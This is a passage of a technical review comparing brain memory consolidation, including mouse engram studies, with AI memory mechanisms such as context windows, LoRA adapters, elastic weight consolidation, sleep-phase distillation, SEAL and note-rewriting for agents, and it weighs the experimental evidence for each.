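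Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, studied memories that had failed to consolidate properly. A mouse normally spends more time with a stranger than with a cagemate, but loses this preference once it knows the stranger. Mice kept awake for six hours after the first meeting treated the stranger as new the next day. Shining light on the labelled neurons restored recognition. Another group received the light three days after the meeting and still recognised the stranger two days later without further light.

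The team also had mice meet two strangers on different days and labelled the neurons active during only one meeting. After light reactivated those neurons, the mice treated the stranger from that meeting as more familiar. The light had evidently restored something specific to one stranger, which is more informative than freezing. This recovery also means that poor recall after lost sleep does not prove that the brain failed to store the memory. O'Leary and colleagues cite similar recoveries after drugs disrupted consolidation, so drugs that seem to erase a reopened memory may also just block access to it.

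All these experiments show that enough of a trace can survive forgetting to produce the right behaviour, but not that the trace is intact. In the object experiment, the labelled neurons had fewer and smaller spines after two weeks, so some of what learning had built was probably gone. Light drives neurons directly, so it may activate a trace that has become too weak for an ordinary cue. It may also repair the trace by strengthening weakened connections, as Sarma and colleagues suggest. It is also hard to tell from a mouse's response how much detail has come back. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* found that activating labelled hippocampal neurons engaged only some of the regions that are active in natural recall.

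It is harder to show that a memory has been erased than to show that it survives. If stimulating neurons with light fails to bring a memory back, the experimenters may have activated the wrong neurons, or the right ones in the wrong pattern. The trace may still exist, just as an AI model may still hold a fact that it no longer outputs. Nobody knows what share of ordinary forgetting is reversible, because these experiments tested only a few kinds of memory in mice, and the method requires genetic changes that researchers cannot make in healthy people.

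The fly experiments come closest to showing erasure. In *Rac1 Impairs Forgetting-Induced Cellular Plasticity in Mushroom Body Output Neurons*, Cervantes-Sandoval, Davis and Berry (2020) found that forgetting reversed the synaptic weakening caused by learning, but it is unclear whether forgetting undoes the original change or adds a second one that cancels it. For long-term memories in flies, dopamine acting through DAMB only suppresses recall temporarily. The trace that Berry, Guhle and Davis describe stays in place, and the memory later returns.

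## Which AI memory stores resemble the brain's?

Whether a forgotten memory is really gone from an AI system depends on where it was stored. The system can keep information in up to five places, which differ in how much they hold, how quickly they change, how long they last and whether a person can read them.

### Five places to keep information

The context window takes in new text immediately and loses it when the session ends. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) classifies the window as working memory. For each piece of text, the model computes numbers that it later uses to find and draw on that piece. Software keeps these numbers in an attention cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them. A person can read the text in the window, but not the cache.

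External memory has almost unlimited capacity, and software can write an entry in a fraction of a second. Entries last until someone deletes them. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that people can inspect and edit this memory and move it from one agent to another. The context window limits how much of it a model can use at once. If software copies every entry into the window, the text grows with every task the agent completes. If it copies a fixed number of entries, the text stays short but may omit the one the agent needs.

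Some experimental networks also have fast weights, which change while the network is processing text. The network compresses a long text into a fixed number of these weights, so newer material displaces older material, and nobody can read the result. In most designs the changes are lost when the context ends. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) add in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that a separate network used as a memory can also suffer from catastrophic forgetting.

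Adapters last longer. The most common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a block of original weights W fixed and adds a correction, so that the model uses W + (a/r)BA. A and B are thin grids of new numbers, r (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and a is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 needs only 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 131,000. Training an adapter usually takes minutes or hours and produces a file that an operator can attach or remove.

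In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured capacity by training adapters to memorise random sequences, which have no pattern to exploit. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable number. At that rate, the adapter described above could hold about 33 to 56 kilobytes, though a model has many such blocks. Adapters of higher rank stored more bits per trainable number, whereas *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower ranks can be more efficient. Both findings may be right, since the two studies used different material.

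An adapter can also store details that nobody meant it to. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the training data. Ordinary training on correct answers stored 92 per cent of the secret information, while a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secrets by itself.

The base weights have by far the largest capacity inside the model. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate it at about 3.6 bits per weight. They studied models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but if the estimate holds at 7 billion, a model of that size could memorise about 3 gigabytes. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and its knowledge lasts until the next training run. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) explains that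 new training overwrites old behaviour in proportion to how much it changes the model, and that LoRA changes it less than full training does.

### Blocks that update at different rates

Most language models have a context window that changes with every word and base weights that stay fixed after release, with no memory in between. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to H.M.'s amnesia and proposes a continuum memory system to fill the gap. An ordinary model alternates between attention layers, which draw on the context, and feed-forward blocks, which hold much of what it learned in training. The new design replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of blocks that update at different rates.

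Each block collects corrections over a chunk of C steps and then applies them together:

θ_new = θ_old − Σ η_t g_t

Here θ is the block's weights, and the sum runs over the steps in the chunk. The correction g_t is normally the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest at step t, and the learning rate η_t sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction. The chunk's length, C, is the length of the longest chunk in the system divided by the block's update frequency. If the longest chunk is 4,096 steps, blocks with frequencies of 64, 8 and 1 update every 64, 512 and 4,096 steps.

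A slower block may still hold knowledge that new material has overwritten in a fast block. If training also links the blocks' starting values, that knowledge can return to the fast block.

Behrouz and colleagues converted two Llama 3 models to this design and trained them further. In three tests where new categories of text kept arriving, the converted models classified text more accurately than versions that had the same further training but could learn only from context. In another test, models learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang. The ordinary model did far worse after learning both than after learning either alone. After learning both, a model with three extra memory levels scored almost as well as the ordinary model had on each language alone.

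The continuum memory system seems to contribute less to general language ability. When the team removed it from the full architecture, called Hope, accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 58.1 to 57.3 per cent. Removing some other components did more harm.

Like a brain, the design changes on several timescales. Behrouz and colleagues also compare its update rates to fast and slow brain waves, but the comparison is weak because a brain wave's frequency describes rhythmic activity, not how often synapses change. The design also has no offline stage. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the design postpones forgetting without compressing what the model has learned, and that catastrophic forgetting can still occur when all the blocks update at once. The paper proposes adding a separate sleep phase. The corrections waiting at the end of each chunk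 are in effect a candidate update, but the original design has no step that examines them.

### Replay, protection and decay

Older research on catastrophic forgetting produced several methods that resemble brain mechanisms. According to Dorovatas and colleagues, this research mostly treated memory as an aid to training rather than as something a model reads from while performing a task.

The most successful method was the replay buffer, a store of old training examples that developers mix with new ones. This is the same remedy as alternating between items A and B in the two-weight example, and it still works well. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) describes adapting language models to four new kinds of text. With the total amount of training held constant, making old text about a quarter of the material reduced forgetting by about 70 per cent and reduced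 the improvement on the new text by only about 6 per cent. Developers can also repeat old experience exactly for as long as they keep the data, which is difficult for brains.

Generative replay works without the old data. An older snapshot of the model generates artificial examples of what it had learned, and developers add them to the new training data. Kumaran and colleagues suggested that the neocortex may do something similar. The method can pass on the snapshot's mistakes and can't recover details the snapshot has lost.

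Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, needs no examples of the old task while the network learns a new one. Instead, it makes the weights that mattered for the old task harder to change. Training minimises the error on the new task plus a penalty:

(λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

In this formula, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value after training on the old task. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the network's answers on the old task depend on that weight. To calculate it, developers measure how steeply the logarithm of an answer's probability changes with the weight, square that slope, and average the result over the old task's data. The sum covers every weight, and λ sets how much protecting the old task matters relative to learning the new one.

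In the two-weight neuron, the output for item A, with input (1, 0), depends only on the first weight, so F is 1 for that weight and 0 for the other. After learning A, the neuron has weights (1, 0). Training on B with the penalty leaves the first weight at 1 and moves the second to −0.75. These weights fit both items, without any retraining on A.

The method works less well in the opposite order. If the neuron's weights start at (0, 0), its output for B is already correct at 0. That output depends on 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂, so both weights could change without affecting it if the changes cancelled out. But the penalty applies to each weight separately, with F values of 0.36 and 0.64, so it discourages even changes that cancel out. If λ is 1 and the error is half the squared difference from the target, training on A ends near (0.74, 0), where the output is 0.74 for A instead of 1, and 0.44 for B instead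 of 0. By 2025, Behrouz and colleagues were using elastic weight consolidation as a baseline, and their design outperformed it in the classification tests.

Forgetting rules are easier to apply to external memory. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that scores each record's importance. Before consolidation, a record's score falls by about 0.1 per cent an hour, halving in about 29 days. The system also removes low-value records that closely resemble others, and can reduce a record in stages from full detail to a marker that something was once there.

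New summaries in this system start out "silent" and become retrievable after a week, an idea the team took from research on memory traces that form at once but mature slowly. The delay would leave plenty of time for a checkpoint, but maturation depends only on elapsed time, so a false summary matures as fast as a true one. The agent can also retrieve the original record immediately, before anyone has checked the summary. The team has not tested whether maturation helps, because its benchmarks lacked the weeks of repeated retrieval that the process needs.

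### Similar functions and similar names

*The AI Hippocampus* (2026) makes the common comparison of a model's weights to the neocortex and its searchable external stores to the hippocampus. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) warn against calling a component an artificial hippocampus merely because it takes part in retrieval. Other names can also mislead. Kerestecioglu and colleagues describe a batch process that runs every six hours as an implementation of sharp-wave ripples, although it sorts and summarises records without reactivating anything in a network. The ratings below are based on function alone.

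| Brain mechanism | Function | Nearest AI counterpart | Similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate memory | Keeps current information available | Context window and attention cache | High | The window holds far more and keeps the exact text |
| Fast storage in the hippocampus | Captures single events | External memory | Medium | Notes do not train the model unless designers add that step |
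| Pattern completion | Recovers a memory from a partial cue | Search over stored notes | Medium | Search returns a fixed text, while a brain reconstructs the event |
| Slow learning in the neocortex | Builds general knowledge | Training of the base weights | High | Developers normally stop training at release |
| Replay | Reuses earlier experience during learning | Replay buffer | High | The buffer holds exact copies, and developers choose the mixture |
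| Synaptic consolidation | Stabilises recent changes to synapses | Elastic weight consolidation | Medium | The penalty depends on a past task and has no time limit |
| Systems consolidation | Builds lasting knowledge from episodes over time | Experimental sleep phases that change weights | Medium | Most AI systems in use have no such stage |
| Weakening of synapses in sleep | Makes room for new learning | Weight decay and pruning of small weights | Medium | Weight decay also shrinks the largest weights |
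| Active forgetting | Reduces the influence of old memories | Expiry and decay rules for notes | Medium | Software can delete a note completely, while a brain often keeps a trace |
| Reconsolidation | Opens a recalled memory to revision | Editing a note after retrieving it | Low | Software can edit a note at any time |

### Are notes a form of memory?

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that external memory is only lookup. On this view, current agents have the fast half of complementary learning systems but lack the slow half, in which experience changes what the model can do without its notes. Such an agent may collect notes for years without developing expertise.

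The paper supports this with a theorem about combining concepts. Suppose a field has k concepts, such as drugs, and a rule gives the result of combining any two of them. There are then N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An agent with frozen weights has stored the results for n pairs and always gets those right. For the other pairs it has to reason from the examples it retrieves, and its accuracy is at most α. If the target for overall accuracy is 1 − δ, the agent needs

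n ≥ N(1 − δ − α)/(1 − α).

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If α is 0.5 and the target is 95 per cent, the agent must store at least 4,455 of them. If a system instead learns the rule in its weights, the number of examples it needs depends on how complex the rule is, but not on how many concepts there are.

This conclusion holds only if the frozen model falls short of the target on new pairs, however well it reasons. In the example, the theorem sets no minimum once α reaches 0.95. The conclusion also requires that the trained system can represent the rule and that training finds it. An earlier argument in the paper was meant to show that the frozen model must fall short. According to the revised version, that argument works only under extra conditions, and otherwise researchers must measure α for the task.

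In the paper's example, each concept is a number, and the rule is to multiply two of them, add an unknown constant c, and take the remainder after dividing by a prime number. If the prime is 97 and combining 12 with 9 gives 20, then c must be 9, because 12 × 9 = 108 leaves a remainder of 11, which is 9 short of 20. A capable frozen language model given the form of the rule could work out c from this one case, write it down, and answer every other pair, although the paper assumes that frozen models are bad at this arithmetic. The theorem gives the trained system the form of the rule in advance, so it is fair to give it to the frozen model too.

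Experiments also cast doubt on the assumption about training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared giving Gemini 1.5 Flash new information in its context with fine-tuning it on that information, which means further training its weights. James McClelland, who helped create complementary learning systems theory, was a co-author. In one test, the model was given facts such as which fictional person directed a certain film. When asked to name the person from the description, it was almost always right with the facts in context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Context also worked better in a preliminary test that is closer to the theorem, which used new combinations of rules.

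*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller difference using artificial languages. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on cases like those in training, and the two did equally well on unfamiliar ones. *Latent learning* (2025) suggests that storing knowledge in weights may tie it to the format and task in which it was learned, whereas retrieving an episode allows more flexible use.

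Fine-tuning worked much better when Lampinen and colleagues first had the model draw inferences from the facts in context and then added those inferences to the training data. In many tests, fine-tuning on this expanded data worked better than learning from context. This supports the paper's broader case for having both a slow and a fast system, because fine-tuning, the slow one, did best after the model had worked through the material in context, the fast one.

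Notes can also improve performance on practical tasks. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) paired two frozen models with a memory that turned past attempts at banking tasks into written rules. Success rose to 1.6 times the baseline when the system learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also received corrections. Each model also benefited from the other's notes. The researchers work for a company called The Memory Company. The gains built up over repeated trials, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems.

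Good notes are hard to write, however. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a model must work out what a fresh copy of itself would not know and express it briefly, and that current models do this poorly. Models may also struggle to use the text they are given. When *CL-bench* (2026) tested whether models could learn new knowledge from supplied text, the best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks, though much stronger models have appeared since. Larger context windows may not be enough either. The "memo" paper cites evidence that models with windows of 128,000 tokens (small pieces of text) used only about 20,000 effectively.

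The claim that notes put a ceiling on generalisation is therefore too strong for capable models. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* accepts that its claim about performance would fail wherever a frozen system consistently matched one that learns, and offers no experiment comparing the two with equal resources. Its narrower claim, that an agent without its notes has learned nothing, is sound. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that continual learning should make a model more competent, not only manage its context.

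Relying on notes partly helps with control, because deleting a bad note can remove the lesson. Letta, a company that sells agent memory, wants agents to learn mainly in text, which they could carry from one model to the next. The "memo" paper proposes keeping personal and temporary information in notes that people can delete, and lasting lessons in separate adapters that operators can switch off.

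### Copies, pauses and snapshots

Whichever store engineers use, they can do several things with a model that nobody can do with a brain. They can copy it exactly, train one copy and leave the other alone. They can compute an update and wait as long as they like before applying it. They can ask both versions the same questions, compare the answers, and restore the old version if the new one is worse. Neuroscientists usually have to compare different animals, as de Vivo and colleagues did.

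Salehjahromi and colleagues conclude that language models are ahead of brains in experimental access, not in memory itself. They also say that nobody can yet delete one memory from a brain or a language model without changing related knowledge, or guarantee that an edit will have no side effects. Comparing two sets of weights shows which ones changed but not every effect on behaviour, and test questions reveal only the differences someone thought to look for. Undoing a change also requires restoring every store it affected. If an agent has written a false account number in its notes, reloading its old weights won't remove it.

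## Does a sleep phase help when learning changes the weights?

Restoring an old snapshot discards newer learning, so it would be better for one set of weights to hold both old and new knowledge. Brains seem to do this partly during sleep, and several research groups have given artificial networks an offline phase too. These networks usually do better than the same networks without one. However, researchers use "sleep" for quite different procedures. Much of the measured benefit also comes from extra computation and training text, which may not need a separate phase.

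### Replay from noise

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues introduced Sleep Replay Consolidation in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks* (2022). They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, beginning with 0 and 1, and followed each pair with a sleep phase. During sleep, the network received noise, with each input pixel switching on at random, more often if it had been bright on average in past training. A connection grew stronger when the units at both ends fired in turn, and weaker when the receiving unit fired but the sending one was silent. The network received no old images or correct answers, so any replay had to come from patterns already in its weights.

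Without sleep, the network finished with 19 per cent accuracy on all ten digits, about what it would score if it retained only the last pair. With sleep, it reached 48 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, sleep raised accuracy from 19 to 45 per cent. Elastic weight consolidation barely helped on either test. Training on everything at once gave 98 per cent for the digits and 72 per cent for the photographs, so sleep recovered only part of what the network had lost.

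A simpler network with four black-and-white patterns showed how this could work. After it learned the second two patterns, the pixels they shared with the first two activated the wrong outputs when the network saw an old pattern. Sleep left the connections to the old outputs unchanged, but made the connections from pixels unique to the old patterns to the new outputs negative, so the old patterns suppressed the wrong outputs. The old knowledge had therefore still been in the weights before sleep, even though the network could not use it, rather like the forgotten memories that O'Leary and colleagues revived in mice.

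Recovering the older material often reduced accuracy on the newest. In a test with photographs of birds, sleep raised accuracy on the first half of the species from 5 to 63 per cent, but accuracy on the second half fell from 95 to 45. On the digits, a replay buffer with only 0.75 per cent of the old images reached 80 per cent, much better than sleep. Combining the two methods worked best, with 86 per cent on the digits and 58 on CIFAR-10, so sleep adds to what a small buffer can do.

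### Extra passes over text the model is about to lose

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, deal with a different problem, which is how a language model can reason about text that has left its context window. Their models combine ordinary attention with a compressed record in fast weights. For each piece of text, the fast weights S change roughly as follows:

S_new = αS_old + βvkᵀ

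Here k is a list of numbers that identifies the piece, and v is a list that represents what to store with it. α sets how much of the old record remains, and β sets how strongly the new item enters.

An ordinary model of this type reads the text once and clears its attention cache when the window is full. In the new method, the model goes over the window's contents several times before clearing the cache. Each pass starts from the previous one's results and updates the fast weights again. The model later answers questions in a single pass, as quickly as the ordinary model does.

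One test separated remembering from working something out. The model read four strings of 24 zeros and ones, and its cache was cleared before it answered. For each string, it had to give the first digit after 32 rounds of a fixed rule that rewrites every digit according to its neighbours. More rounds make the task harder without adding anything to remember. With one pass, the model got all four digits right about 10 per cent of the time, close to guessing. It reached about 20 per cent with two passes and over 30 per cent with three or four.

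The benefit also appeared in math word problems padded with irrelevant text. Lee and colleagues adapted two existing models and trained them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Arithmetic steps in the problem | Correct with one pass | Correct with extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 1.4 billion weights | 6 | 41.9% | 61.5% (four passes) |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion weights | 8 | 21.0% | 27.2% (four passes) |
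| Jet-Nemotron, 2 billion weights | 6 | 74.2% | 81.2% (six passes) |
| Jet-Nemotron, 2 billion weights | 8 | 35.1% | 38.8% (six passes) |

With a much smaller window of 512 tokens, extra passes raised accuracy even on two-step problems, from 59.6 to 90.5 per cent. Here they probably helped the model pick out the relevant facts as well as reason about them.

Lee and colleagues gave every version the same data in the same order, and in the tests on small models they chose the learning rate that suited the one-pass version. These conditions were fair, but the versions did not get equal computation, since training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes. The experiments therefore show that more computation before the text disappears is useful, and that a model can do this work before anyone asks a question. They provide little evidence about catastrophic forgetting, because the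 ordinary weights do not change during sleep and the fast weights start again from zero with each new sequence.

### Compute, consolidate, update

*Language Models Need Sleep*, by Behrouz and colleagues, has almost the same title, but its method changes weights that are meant to last. Two of the researchers presented the method again in October 2026 in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. They intend it to let models keep learning new facts without catastrophic forgetting.

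The method builds on Nested Learning, which uses a chain of blocks that update at different rates. When a fast block updates, it may overwrite knowledge that no slower block holds yet. A sleep phase therefore runs just before each update of a fast block and is meant to save this knowledge in the next slower block. If the fast block updates every 1,000 steps and the slower one every 10,000, there are ten sleep phases for each update of the slower block.

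Saving so much in the slower block could overwrite what is already there, so each sleep adds some capacity. The blocks are mixtures of experts, meaning that each contains several small networks and a router that chooses which of them to use for each piece of text. The new capacity is a low-rank expert, built like an adapter. Sleep then has three steps:

1. Compute. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them.
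2. Consolidate. The system compares two versions of the model. The "teacher" is the model as it stands. The "student" has the fast block's new weights and a new expert in the slower block, but lacks the experts that earlier sleeps added to the fast block. The system trains only the new expert, until the student behaves as much like the teacher as possible.
3. Update. The fast block's new weights take effect, its old added experts are reset to free their capacity, and the new expert starts work in the slower block.

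The system has to wait before applying the update because it needs the new weights to build the student and the old weights to run the teacher. The pause would also give someone time to inspect the pending update, but the procedure doesn't include an inspection.

Preserving old behaviour can conflict with learning. Suppose the two-weight neuron from earlier is at (1, 0), and a pending correction for item B would move it to (0.64, −0.48). The correction fixes B but cuts the answer for A from 1 to 0.64. Extra weights of (0.36, 0) would restore A. But if the student must also match the teacher on B, training pulls B back towards its old, wrong answer of 0.6. The only extra weights that match both old answers are (0.36, 0.48), which cancel the correction. A router could avoid this by using the new expert for inputs like A but not for inputs like B.

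### How the student copies the teacher

Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The model takes in no outside text during sleep, so the teacher generates the practice material. At each point in a text, the system compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to every possible next token. The divergence D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The system compares them on the student's text as well as the teacher's, so that training corrects the student's own mistakes.

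Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained in this way had the teacher's knowledge but did not use it well. They added a second exercise, in which the student sees the beginning of a passage that the teacher wrote and has to continue it. The reward for a continuation is

r = γr_meaning + (1 − γ)r_wording

The first part, r_meaning, is 1 if a separate, frozen model judges that the two continuations mean the same, and 0 otherwise. To calculate r_wording, the system counts the tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one continuation into the other, divides by the length of the longer one, and subtracts the result from 1. If the number of edits exceeds a limit, r_wording is 0. Suppose the teacher's continuation has 20 tokens, the student's has 18, and four edits separate them. If four edits are within the limit, r_wording is 0.8. If the meaning also matches and γ is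 0.5, the total reward is 0.9.

Training then adjusts the new expert to maximize the average of (1 − α)r − αD, where α sets the balance between the reward r and the divergence D. Both terms measure only how closely the student follows the teacher. If the teacher's output states that a supplier has changed banks, the student scores higher for producing the same statement, whether or not it is true.

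### SEAL and the dreaming stage

Behrouz and colleagues follow consolidation with a stage they call dreaming, in which the model trains on data it generated itself. They adapted this stage from SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues designed to help a model put new information into its weights (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025).

In SEAL, a model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. The system trains an adapter for a copy of the model on this list, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. It does this for several lists and trains the original model to write more like the list whose copy scored best. The process is slow because training and testing on each list takes 30 to 45 seconds. It also does not prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its performance on the earlier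 passages gradually declined.

Behrouz and colleagues made two main changes. First, their system generates many texts but discards most before the compute-intensive trials, keeping those that would change the weights most in training and a few random ones for variety. Second, while the model writes, its router also picks an expert at random, which brings in unrelated knowledge and may lead to new combinations.

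Both methods need a way to tell whether a copy has improved, and these experiments used questions with known answers. An agent that reads a new document at work will rarely have such questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write them itself while it can still see the document. That would make the method easier to use, but a model that misunderstood the document could make the same mistake in its questions and its study material.

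### Answering questions without the text

To test the whole method, Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's experiment. Models learned from passages in SQuAD, a standard set of texts with questions, and then answered the questions without the passages. In one version the models learned a single passage, and in the other they learned 200 passages in one training run.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
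|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training on the text | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without selection of texts by their effect on the weights | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Sleep without the random expert | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

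The last three rows appear to be variants of the four-level version. If so, dreaming accounts for most of the benefit. For single passages, full Sleep beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15.5 points, and removing dreaming reduced that lead by 13.2 points. Consolidation, the added experts and the extra memory levels together account for the other 2.3. With 200 passages, their share was larger, at 4.2 of 14.2 points, which makes sense if consolidation matters more when there are more passages to keep separate.

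The SEAL experiments help explain why dreaming works. In Zweiger and colleagues' own runs, a model trained on the passage alone scored 33.5 per cent. When it also trained on implications it had written itself, it scored 39.7 per cent before practising writing them and 47.0 per cent after. Using implications written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model, gave 46.3 per cent. Much of the gain therefore comes from having the same facts expressed in several useful ways, and another model can write these about as well as the practised model can.

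Two-level Sleep leads SEAL by only 1.4 points for one passage and 1.1 for 200. The 200-passage test had 974 questions, so chance could easily shift a score by a point or two. The instructions given to the model may matter more. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) re-ran SEAL with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and trained it on its self-written text without the original passage. The model scored 50.3 per cent when told to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, over five points more than when told to list implications. When it devised its own instructions, its best score was 45.1 per cent. The study was a partial replication of SEAL and did not test Sleep.

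The 200-passage test also leaves out the hardest part of continual learning. The model learned all the passages together, so the result does not show whether a fact learned in the first sleep phase would survive the next hundred sleep phases.

### Learning one thing after another

Two other tests, both from the Nested Learning work, did present material in sequence, and used consolidation without dreaming. One test involved classifying text as new categories arrived. Behrouz and colleagues report that consolidation beat both elastic weight consolidation and their own earlier design on all three datasets. The comparison with the earlier design is the best evidence that consolidation improves on blocks that only update at different rates.

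The other was the translation test with Manchu and Kalamang. Models with consolidation kept more of what they had learned than an ordinary model that relied on its context, and each added consolidation stage helped. With three stages, the model translated nearly as well after learning both languages as after learning either alone. Ordinary fine-tuning led to catastrophic forgetting in at least one of the languages. However, Nested Learning had already achieved a similar recovery with three extra memory levels and no sleep. The new test did not compare its consolidation stages with the same number of memory levels without sleep, so it is unclear how much sleep added.

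A third test evaluated the full method on abstract puzzles, in which a model sees a few examples of a change to a coloured grid and must apply the same change to a new one. Sleep succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80 per cent), and SEAL in 29 (72.5 per cent). This is weak evidence, because there were only eight test puzzles, each attempted five times. An untrained version of the self-editing method scored 20 per cent in the SEAL paper but only 10 per cent in the Sleep paper (the baseline seems to be the same in both). That four-attempt difference is larger than the three-attempt difference between Sleep and SEAL. The researchers had also chosen puzzles that the small model could solve with suitable training, and a configuration designed by people solved them all.

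### Is the separate phase responsible?

To isolate the effect of a separate sleep phase, researchers would have to compare two models with the same added experts, training text and computation, where one pauses to consolidate and the other learns continuously. Behrouz and colleagues do not report this comparison, but their tests on competition mathematics, which used consolidation alone with Qwen3-8B, allow a rough estimate of what some of the components contribute.

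| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.8% | 68.1% | 42.4% |
| Self-distillation | 76.6% | 67.4% | 45.1% |
| Self-distillation with added capacity | 77.9% | 68.2% | 45.9% |
| Sleep without added capacity | 78.2% | 67.9% | 44.9% |
| Sleep without the imitation exercise | 76.8% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Sleep | 79.2% | 69.0% | 46.1% |

Self-distillation here is a rival method in which the model acts as its own teacher after seeing a worked solution. Added capacity raised the scores of both this method and Sleep by about one point, so the benefit is not specific to sleep. The imitation exercise added 1 to 2.5 points. All these differences are small, since an AIME has only 30 problems and each counts for 3.3 points, though averaging over 16 attempts reduces the noise.

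Sleep's extra computation explains some of the results but probably not all of them. Sleep and ordinary fine-tuning both ran for 100 training steps in these tests, but Sleep used about four times as much computation. When Behrouz and colleagues let fine-tuning continue until it matched Sleep's scores, it took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as Sleep. This suggests that Sleep uses computation more efficiently than ordinary fine-tuning, though the reason could be distillation rather than the pause.

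Some evidence supports keeping one store slow. In tests on long documents, performance fell when Behrouz and colleagues made the slowest block update more often. This fits the claim in complementary learning systems theory that lasting knowledge should change gradually, although a block can update rarely without a sleep phase.

*Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) provides a more direct test, using small networks of units that oscillate like linked pendulums. If the connections change while the network is active, all the units may fall into the same rhythm, and the network can no longer represent different things. Trappe's networks marked connections for change while awake and changed them only during sleep. With the same limit on the overall size of the weights, this expanded the range of stable learning by 67 per cent. Separating the two steps seems to matter in itself here, but it solves a problem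 specific to oscillating networks, so the result may not carry over to language models.

Other continual-learning methods use distillation without a sleep phase or added capacity. Behrouz and colleagues describe one by Idan Shenfeld and others that causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. In this method, a copy of the model that is given demonstrations teaches a copy that is not. Another method repeatedly extracts lessons from a model's experience in use and distils them into the weights.

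Distillation also has risks. Behrouz and colleagues cite work by Jeonghye Kim and others in which a student model learned mathematics from a teacher that had been given detailed solutions. The student stopped expressing uncertainty as it reasoned, and its performance on unfamiliar problems fell by up to 40 per cent. Other researchers found that repeated self-distillation could make training collapse. Behrouz and colleagues argue that consolidating before dreaming should reduce such risks. This is plausible but needs testing over many more sleep cycles.

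## Does rewriting notes between sessions help AI agents?

An agent can also consolidate its experience without changing its weights, by rewriting the notes it takes while it works. Between sessions, the same model or another one reviews these notes, often together with full transcripts of the sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and looks for patterns that no single session would reveal. Several companies call this process dreaming, but it differs from the dreaming stage in Behrouz and colleagues' method, in which a model trains its weights on text it has generated.

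Rewriting notes between sessions grew out of sleep-time compute, which Kevin Lin and colleagues at Letta and the University of California, Berkeley proposed in 2025. A model normally does all its reasoning after a question arrives, while the user waits. With sleep-time compute, it works through the available material beforehand and can use the results for many later questions. Developers then applied this approach to agents' notes. An agent writes each note before knowing what will matter, so the note is partly a guess. A later pass can use hindsight and compare sessions.

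Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began offering developers a way to rewrite agents' notes between sessions in May 2026 (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). According to The Decoder, the process builds a new store of notes from the existing one and up to 100 past sessions, removing duplicates and outdated entries.

### Training a model to rewrite notes

*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of the idea. Following complementary learning systems theory, it divides the work between two language models, a fast writer and a slow consolidator. After each session, the writer records facts and procedures without looking at existing notes, and links each note to its source transcript. Every eight or ten sessions, the consolidator takes the new notes and any older ones the agent used in that period. It can also search the store and open the original transcripts.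 It then writes a new set of notes that replaces the whole group, so information stays in use only if the consolidator writes it down again. Each rewritten note most often drew on five earlier ones.

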